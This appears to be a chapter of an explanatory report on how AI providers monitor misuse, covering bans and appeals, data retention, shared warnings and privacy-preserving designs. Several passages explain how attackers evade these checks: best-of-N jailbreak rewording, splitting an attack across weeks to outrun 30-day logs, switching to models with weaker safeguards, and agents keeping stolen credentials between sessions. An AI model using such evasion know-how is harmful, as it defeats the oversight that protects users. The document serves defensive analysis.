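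EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) calls the reports unverified. They cannot show how many bans were mistaken, because users who resold access have as much reason to complain as those who did not. One subscriber, a member of OpenAI's access programme for cybersecurity specialists, suspected that logging in through VPN servers in different countries had caused the ban. A VPN hides a user's location by sending traffic through another computer. VPNLab.io's *ChatGPT is deactivating accounts without warning, even $200 Pro subscribers* (2026) says that nothing confirmed this suspicion. The Russian influence operators also used VPNs, as do many legitimate users.

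An earlier case is better evidence of a wrongful ban, because OpenAI admitted the mistake. 机器之心 describes a security researcher whom OpenAI banned for "Cyber Abuse" after they did reverse engineering (working out how a program operates by examining it). Eleven days later, OpenAI restored the account, apologised and said it had never prohibited reverse engineering. The case shows that a serious mistake can happen, but not how common such mistakes are.

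### What an appeal needs

A person can answer an accusation only if they know roughly what it is. Someone told only "policy violation" may try to explain their conversations when the provider actually flagged a payment card they share with a former housemate. Revealing every signal would teach attackers what to avoid, but the provider could name the type of evidence, for example "a payment method also used by a banned account", and ask for an explanation.

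Someone other than the first reviewer should then decide the appeal, using any new information. VPNLab.io reports that several users complained in November that OpenAI had rejected their appeals within minutes. If this is true, OpenAI probably did not investigate those cases closely, though a provider can also reject a clear case quickly and correctly. During the appeal, the provider could let the person download their work but not use the model.

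The number of successful appeals is a poor measure of wrongful bans because some innocent people never appeal and others cannot prove their innocence. A provider could get a better estimate by reviewing a random sample of all bans, whether or not the user appealed. If reviewers found 10 mistakes in 500 bans, the estimated rate would be 2%, with a plausible range of about 1% to 4%. Users would learn more if the provider published this rate than if it published the total number of bans.

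### Reports to the police

A provider can restore a banned account, but it cannot undo a police investigation. The required level of confidence should therefore depend on what happens next. If acting on a correct suspicion prevents harm *B*, and acting on a wrong one causes harm *C*, then acting does more good than harm on average when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*),

where *p* is the probability that the suspicion is correct. If a ban prevents four times as much harm as a wrongful ban causes, the provider should be more than 20% sure. A brief pause for an identity check causes less harm to an innocent person, so it needs less certainty.

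For a possible killing, *B* is so large that the formula could justify reporting even an unlikely threat. But if a provider sends the police thousands of mistaken reports, the police will have less time for each one, and the benefit of reporting falls. A provider should therefore have trained staff check whether a message shows signs of a real plan, such as a named target, a date or access to a weapon, or is a dark joke or a scene from a novel.

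Linking accounts could matter if someone opens a second account after a ban. Suppose the odds that an unknown user is planning violence are one in a million, and that such a person is ten times as likely as anyone else to send a particular message. Receiving that message raises the odds to only one in 100,000. If the provider knows that the user had a previous account, and the odds based on that account were one in 100, the same message raises them to about one in ten. That would justify an urgent review, which the new account would not have received on its own.

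Even if two accounts were correctly linked, a one-in-ten chance that the threat is real would not settle whether to call the police, because nine innocent people would be reported for each real threat. The link could also be wrong and cast suspicion on a brother who uses the same laptop. Staff need to check how strong the link is before they use the old account's history against the new account's owner.

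### Sharing warnings between companies

A provider can share indicators, such as domain names or network addresses, so that other companies can search for the same operation. Anthropic shares indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities.

Sharing information between companies helped in a case where each could see only part of the scheme. Anthropic found a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to pose as people looking for a partner. In two weeks, over 4,700 fake personas talked to at least 25,000 users. Each exchange on its own looked like ordinary role-play. The studio also used other companies' models to suggest replies for paid workers and create profile pictures. Anthropic shared its findings with those companies and told Apple and Google how the studio had hidden features from their app reviewers.

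Without such cooperation, an attacker can also move to the company with the weakest defences. Anthropic says employees of the Chinese AI company Zhipu stopped trying to use Anthropic's Fable model for cybersecurity tasks and switched to an older Claude model and another company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

Shared warnings also spread mistakes. If Anthropic wrongly lists a small firm's network address and four other companies block it automatically, the firm loses access to five services. It may have to appeal to each company separately, and some may not know why the address was listed. Addresses are also reassigned, so a warning that was accurate in April may point to an innocent customer by October.

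Companies that share warnings can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose company A has evidence about an account that favours an attack by 1,000 to 1. Company B bans the account because of A's warning, and A then counts B's ban as independent evidence of the same strength. A now puts the evidence at a million to one, although nobody has learned anything new. If B had found the account through its own payment records before hearing from A, its finding would be real confirmation.

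Each warning should therefore include the type of evidence, the date, the company that first found it and an expiry date. The receiving company should check the warning against its own records before it bans anyone. If the first company discovers a mistake, it must send a correction to every company that received the warning, and those companies must review any bans that relied on it.

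## What monitoring requires providers to keep, and designs that keep less

A provider can connect today's request with one from three weeks ago only if it has some record of the earlier one, so how long it keeps records affects which attackers it can catch. In the earlier example, each transcript from a divided attack tripled the odds of an attack, which became more likely than not at the thirteenth. An attacker who sends one part a week leaves at most five transcripts in a 30-day log, which brings the odds to only about 1 in 4,000. The log would have to cover 12 weeks to hold thirteen.

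### How long providers keep conversations

Thirty days is the most common retention period. OpenAI uses it for the abuse-monitoring logs it keeps on companies that build on its models. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data* gives the same period for consumers who don't let the company train on their chats. *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, by a Microsoft employee (Singh, 2025), gives the same limit for Microsoft's cloud version of OpenAI's models. Google's consumer terms of 2025 allowed much longer storage.

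| Service | Usual period | What the provider may keep longer | How to shorten the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's interface for developers | Up to 30 days | Content it needs for legal reasons or to protect its services or other people | Approved companies can get zero data retention |
| Anthropic's consumer apps | Up to 30 days with training off, up to five years with it on | Flagged chats for up to two years, their safety scores for up to seven | Turn training off |
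| Google's Gemini app | 18 months by default | Chats seen by human reviewers, for up to three years | Turn activity off, which leaves up to 72 hours |
| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI | Up to 30 days | | Approved companies can get modified monitoring, which stores no prompts or answers |

Anthropic has the same two-year and seven-year limits for flagged chats in its business products. Over periods this long, many flagged chats can accumulate even if flags are rare. Suppose a company's employees have 10,000 conversations a day and the provider flags 1% of them. A 30-day log of all conversations holds 300,000, while a two-year archive of flagged ones grows to 73,000. Many of those 73,000 will be false alarms, and flagged conversations are likely to cover more sensitive subjects than the rest.

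If a provider keeps a safety score longer than the conversation it came from, it could use a five-year-old score against someone when neither side can reread the conversation to check whether the classifier was right.

### What zero data retention does not cover

Under zero data retention, the provider does not store prompts or answers after it responds. OpenAI requires companies to apply for it, and some features are not covered because they need storage to work. For example, OpenAI keeps an uploaded file until it expires or the customer deletes it. Even for eligible features, OpenAI may keep the encrypted results of prompt caching on its processors for up to 24 hours.

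OpenAI also scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material. If a classifier finds a possible match, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to check, whatever the customer's settings. US law requires the company to report any apparent abuse material.

The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that zero data retention never applied to OpenAI's consumer plans (Free, Plus, Go and Pro). Consumers, who have the least bargaining power, therefore depend most on the provider's ordinary deletion rules.

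### Stricter terms for the strongest models

Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic began on June 9, 2026 to keep prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days on every platform that offers them. *Covered Models* lists six such models, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to the 5.2 versions of November. Business customers with zero retention could keep it for older models but had to give it up for these.

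According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* (2026), many businesses declined to use Fable 5 under the rule, and the ARC Prize Foundation would not run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its secret test questions. In a risk report that August, Anthropic acknowledged that the rule would be unpopular and that it could lose business if competitors did not do the same.

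Anthropic later relaxed the rule. It now offers eligible companies zero retention with the Fable models for their own internal use. This is a temporary step towards a system that stores the logs with the customer. Companies in its verification programme for cybersecurity work must accept retention unless they have this exemption, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards*.

OpenAI still offers zero retention for its strongest models, with two exceptions. After notifying a customer in writing, it can require encrypted storage for a particular model, with no human review unless the law requires it. If it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it can instead keep the conversations its classifiers flag and let staff read them.

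### The case against keeping conversations

Anything a provider stores can leak. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, containing more than a million lines of logs that included users' chats. Better security lowers this risk, but a provider can eliminate it only by deleting the data.

Employees may also read stored chats. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* allows staff to review flagged content. Anthropic lets approved reviewers read flagged conversations with its covered models and records their access. A lawyer who has promised a client confidentiality may break that promise as soon as a reviewer opens a chat containing the client's information, even if the reviewer handles it properly.

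A provider can find new uses for the data it keeps. An older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* ruled out most training on users' chats, until the company changed its consumer terms in 2025. Anthropic applied the change only to new and resumed chats, but it still had the text of the others, so users relied on its decision to exclude them.

Courts can demand the data too. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023 and wanted to search ChatGPT's answers for copies of its articles. In May 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve answers it would normally have deleted, including those in chats that users had erased. OpenAI objected and lost. Customers with zero retention were unaffected because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve.

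OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted chats ended on September 26, 2025, after more than four months, but it had to keep what it had already saved under the order. The court then ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a random sample of 20 million ordinary chats with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld that decision in January 2026. Users' chats could be included without any suspicion of wrongdoing. A court order can therefore override a provider's promise to delete chats after 30 days.

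### Why safety teams want a record

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues for storing data long enough to connect sessions and accounts, because misuse can be spread across many of them. When someone steals a login, for example, the requests come from a trusted account. The only sign of misuse may be a change in the account's behaviour, which the provider can't detect without a record of earlier behaviour. Monitoring also protects privacy in this case, because the thief may be looking through the victim's files.

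Another is "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords a blocked request until one version gets through. If each version has an independent 0.5% chance, the probability that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%. A filter that keeps no record of earlier attempts cannot detect the repetition.

Autonomous agents make the problem more urgent. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an attack on roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent delegated tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

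These examples justify keeping some information, but not always the full text. A count of blocked requests would reveal the 300 attempts, and login times and network addresses might reveal the stolen account. The delegated attack is the strongest argument for keeping content, since each agent's task could look like ordinary technical work.

### What European law asks

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to collect personal data for a specific purpose, use no more than is necessary for that purpose, and delete the data when it is no longer needed. A provider that keeps logs to detect cyberattacks cannot simply start using them to choose advertisements. The regulation does not set a number of days for keeping data.

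The company also needs a legal ground. For security monitoring this is often its "legitimate interests", which involve three tests:

1. The interest must be lawful and real. Preventing fraud qualifies, for example.
2. The processing must be necessary, so there must be no equally effective method that intrudes less.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest.

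The second test becomes harder to pass as technology improves. If a monitor that never shows text to staff catches as many attacks as one that does, the provider loses its main reason for giving staff routine access to that text.

The third test depends partly on how much each extra piece of data adds. In the tests by Brown and colleagues described earlier, combining evidence across accounts raised detection from 55% to 66% of attacks without more false alarms. That is a real benefit, but a regulator could still ask whether it requires keeping everyone's text for 30 days. Suppose a provider catches 80 of 100 attacks with a 30-day log and 84 with a 90-day log. Storing three times as much data to catch four more attacks may be proportionate for biological weapons but probably isn't for spam.

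The GDPR requires a justification beyond legitimate interests for processing information about matters such as health, religion or sexuality. People tell assistants about all three, and a provider cannot know which chats contain such information without processing the chats. The regulation also restricts decisions made entirely by software if they seriously affect someone, and usually gives the person a right to human review. An automated ban that cuts off someone's livelihood could qualify.

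### Keeping scores or embeddings instead of text

A provider could delete each conversation after scoring it and keep only a running total for each account. A total is enough because multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms. A transcript that triples the odds adds log 3, or about 1.1. After thirteen such transcripts the total is 14.3, which is above the 13.8 needed to outweigh starting odds of one in a million. The provider would catch the slow attacker who escaped the 30-day log, and a thief who stole the totals would learn very little about what anyone had written.

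If the attacker uses several accounts, the provider can combine the totals of accounts that share a payment card. But it can no longer link accounts by similar wording, check whether thirteen unusual transcripts came from one homework exercise, or apply a better classifier to old conversations. A user who appeals has no text to point to unless they kept a copy.

Embeddings preserve more information than this, as lists of numbers that let the provider find similar requests from different accounts, as TwinGate does. They can reveal the original text, even though they look meaningless to a person. In 2023, Morris and colleagues reconstructed texts by repeatedly guessing the text, embedding the guess, comparing the result with the original embedding and correcting the guess. They recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly, and also recovered full names from clinical notes.

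Longer texts are harder to recover from embeddings. A provider could make recovery harder by storing fewer or less precise numbers, but this would also make it harder to tell whether two requests are related. Until someone measures how much a particular system's embeddings reveal, a provider should protect them as carefully as the conversations.

### Keeping text only after a flag

Under its exception for severe risks, OpenAI keeps only what its classifiers flag, which is far less than a complete log. If a classifier flags 1% of harmless conversations, no text is kept from the other 99%.

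A provider that keeps only flagged entries can miss a divided attack, because the attacker chooses parts that look harmless. Suppose an attack has 20 parts and the classifier flags each with a probability of 10%. The provider has an 88% chance of keeping at least one part, but only a 4% chance of keeping five or more. A monitor that needs five suspicious entries before it reviews a group would nearly always miss the attack.

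Lowering the threshold saves more parts but also more innocent people's chats. A provider could instead use the first flag to start keeping everything from that account for a limited time. The provider would still lack the earlier parts, but if an attacker had finished three of 20 steps when flagged, it would have a fairly complete record of the rest.

### Summaries of large groups

A provider that only wants to know how people use its assistant can summarise many conversations and delete the originals. When Anthropic uses its Clio system for research, for instance, Clio discards small clusters of similar conversations. A minimum cluster size gives only limited protection. If the minimum were 50 accounts, someone could create 49 that all discuss a certain person's illness, and a cluster would appear if one real user had discussed it too.

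Differential privacy prevents this, because it limits how much any one contribution can change the result, whatever the others contain. Google researchers built it into Urania, a 2025 system modelled on Clio. Urania groups conversations with a clustering method that includes random noise, then extracts keywords from the conversations. It counts each keyword within a group, adds noise to the counts and drops the rare words. A language model writes the summary from the remaining keywords, without access to the conversations, so it cannot repeat them.

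The researchers compared Urania with a version of Clio that adds no noise. As they tightened the privacy limit, the summaries became less detailed and covered fewer topics. A language model used to compare the summaries still rated the private ones better in some cases, perhaps because a summary built from common keywords can describe a large group well.

For catching attackers, the loss is more serious. In a standard method of this kind, a keyword appears only if its noisy count exceeds about

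1 + (*k*/ε) × ln(*k*/2δ),

where *k* is the number of keywords each account may contribute. With ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁸ and one keyword per account, the threshold is about 19, so a network of 20 accounts might just appear. With five keywords per account it is about 98, and the network almost certainly vanishes. Even if it appeared, the summary could not identify the accounts. These summaries can tell a provider that a new type of fraud is spreading, but it needs other records to stop the people responsible.

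### Logs that stay with the customer

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both developed systems that let software examine complete conversations while the customer keeps them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's 30-day rule. Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in November.

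In both designs, the customer stores prompts and responses in its own cloud account. The provider's software reads them there and looks for patterns across sessions. Under Anthropic's system, the customer controls the encryption keys and access rules, and neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can read the text. When the software finds something suspicious, it creates an alert that contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team then investigates using the original logs.

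This suits a bank whose staff are already allowed to see its confidential files. It also gives the reviewer better evidence, because the bank knows whether an employee who probed a server was authorised to test it.

OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert and can act on it, while Anthropic's alerts go directly to the customer. If the customer is the attacker, the alert mainly warns them that they have been noticed. Anthropic reduces this risk by limiting the system to eligible organisations, and its ordinary filters still check requests as they arrive.

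Separate storage also limits what the monitor can connect. It can link two employees of one bank, but linking a customer of that bank's chatbot to an account at another company would require some information to leave both stores. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic does not train its classifiers on the stored conversations. An attack on one bank therefore won't improve the filter that protects another unless the first bank chooses to share what happened.

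*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* argues that a provider's systems may still see text that its employees can't. The provider's software has to decrypt the text before scanning it. The customer must trust that the software sends back only alerts, and that the provider won't quietly widen its definition of misuse. Neither company had published its exact criteria or an independent audit when the article appeared. It was also unclear whether someone suing the AI company could obtain logs held by its customers, though a court can order the customers to hand them over.

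### Hardware that keeps the operator out

A provider can let outsiders check what its software does with the text by running the software in a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. *Private AI* (Sun and Guzzo, 2026) describes the two main components: the hardware isolates the data from employees and from the companies that run the machines, and it signs a report on itself, a process called remote attestation.

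The report contains a fingerprint of the software the machine has loaded. Changing one line of the software changes the fingerprint. The user's device compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions and encrypts the request so that only a machine with a matching fingerprint can open it.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, processes requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes a fingerprint of every version of the server software in a log that it cannot secretly alter, and releases the software so that researchers can look for hidden functions. The phone sends data only to machines whose software is in the log. Apple's staff have no way to log in to a running machine, and the machine deletes each request after answering it. A relay run by another company hides the user's network address, which makes it hard to direct one person's requests to a sabotaged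 machine.

Google's Private AI Compute (November 2025) does something similar for Gemini models on Google's own processors. The security firm NCC Group reviewed it and found, among other things, that response timing might under some conditions reveal who had sent a request. Google considered the risk low because traffic from many users obscures the signal. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a third such system, which is optional for WhatsApp users.

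Attestation proves only which software is running. It doesn't prove that the software has no security holes, so outsiders have to inspect it. The user also has to trust the chip. In October 2025, researchers with physical access to servers used equipment that cost under $1,000 to extract the secret keys that Intel machines use to sign their attestation reports. An operator with such a key could forge a report. The company that users want to keep out often has this physical access, because it controls the building where the servers stand.

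Some checks against abuse remain possible even if the operator can read nothing:

- *On the device.* The phone can screen a request before encrypting it. This helps with accidental or casual misuse, but an expert may be able to alter the device or the app.
- *By counting.* The provider can give each account 100 anonymous single-use tokens a day and require one per request. It learns that a request comes from a valid customer without learning which one. Someone who wants to send 10,000 requests in a day then needs 100 accounts.
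- *Inside the protected machine.* A classifier can read the prompt and refuse it, then forget both.

None of these designs can detect a task divided between sessions, because a machine that deletes everything has no earlier requests to compare. To detect one, the protected software would need to keep its own records, for example in an encrypted database that only approved software can open. It could then compare requests from all customers and send out only alerts. If there are 20 categories and five levels of severity, an alert has 100 possible values and carries less than seven bits of information. This is far too little to contain a conversation, but a false alert can still harm someone.

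Publishing the detector would help attackers avoid it, so the provider could keep the classifier's weights secret and publish only the surrounding program that limits its output to those 100 values. Researchers could then confirm that no text leaves the machine, but they couldn't check whether the classifier flags only cyberattacks or also, for example, conversations with journalists.

Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy*, which presents OpenAI's work on this type of system, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because a new detector may be needed urgently during an attack, but outsiders need time to inspect it. Appeals are difficult because the provider's staff cannot open the conversation. The user could reveal it, but only if they or the system had kept a copy that the provider can check for changes.

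### The designs compared

| Design | What the provider's staff can see | Cross-account patterns that remain detectable | What users must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full logs for 30 days | All text, subject to internal rules | Any pattern that fits within 30 days | The provider's staff, security and deletion |
| Scores only | Numbers, times and accounts | Suspicion that builds up over linked accounts | The classifier, and that the provider deletes the text |
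| Embeddings | Numbers from which they may recover text | Similar requests from different accounts | Much the same as for full logs |
| Text kept after a flag | Flagged conversations | Attacks with several parts that look suspicious by themselves | The classifier and the reviewers |
| Differentially private summaries | Descriptions of large groups | Widespread trends, but not small networks | The provider, while it produces the summaries |
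| Logs held by the customer | At most the type and severity of an alert | Patterns within one customer's traffic | The provider's scanning software and the customer's security team |
| Protected hardware without storage | Almost nothing | Only unusual numbers of requests | The chip maker, the software and those who inspect it |
| Protected hardware with an encrypted database | Alerts | Potentially any pattern, across all customers | The same, as well as the secret classifier and the update process |

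The last design would offer the best combination if it worked as intended, but it is the least tested. A provider can already combine some of the others. It might keep text for seven days and scores for 90, and start keeping an account's text for longer once that account's total score becomes high. With 10,000 conversations a day, it would hold the text of 70,000 conversations instead of 300,000, plus the text kept for the few accounts under suspicion. The attacker who sends one part a week would still reach the threshold at the thirteenth part, on day 85. But by then the provider would have the text of only the last one or two parts, and a reviewer would have to decide from those whether the score was right.
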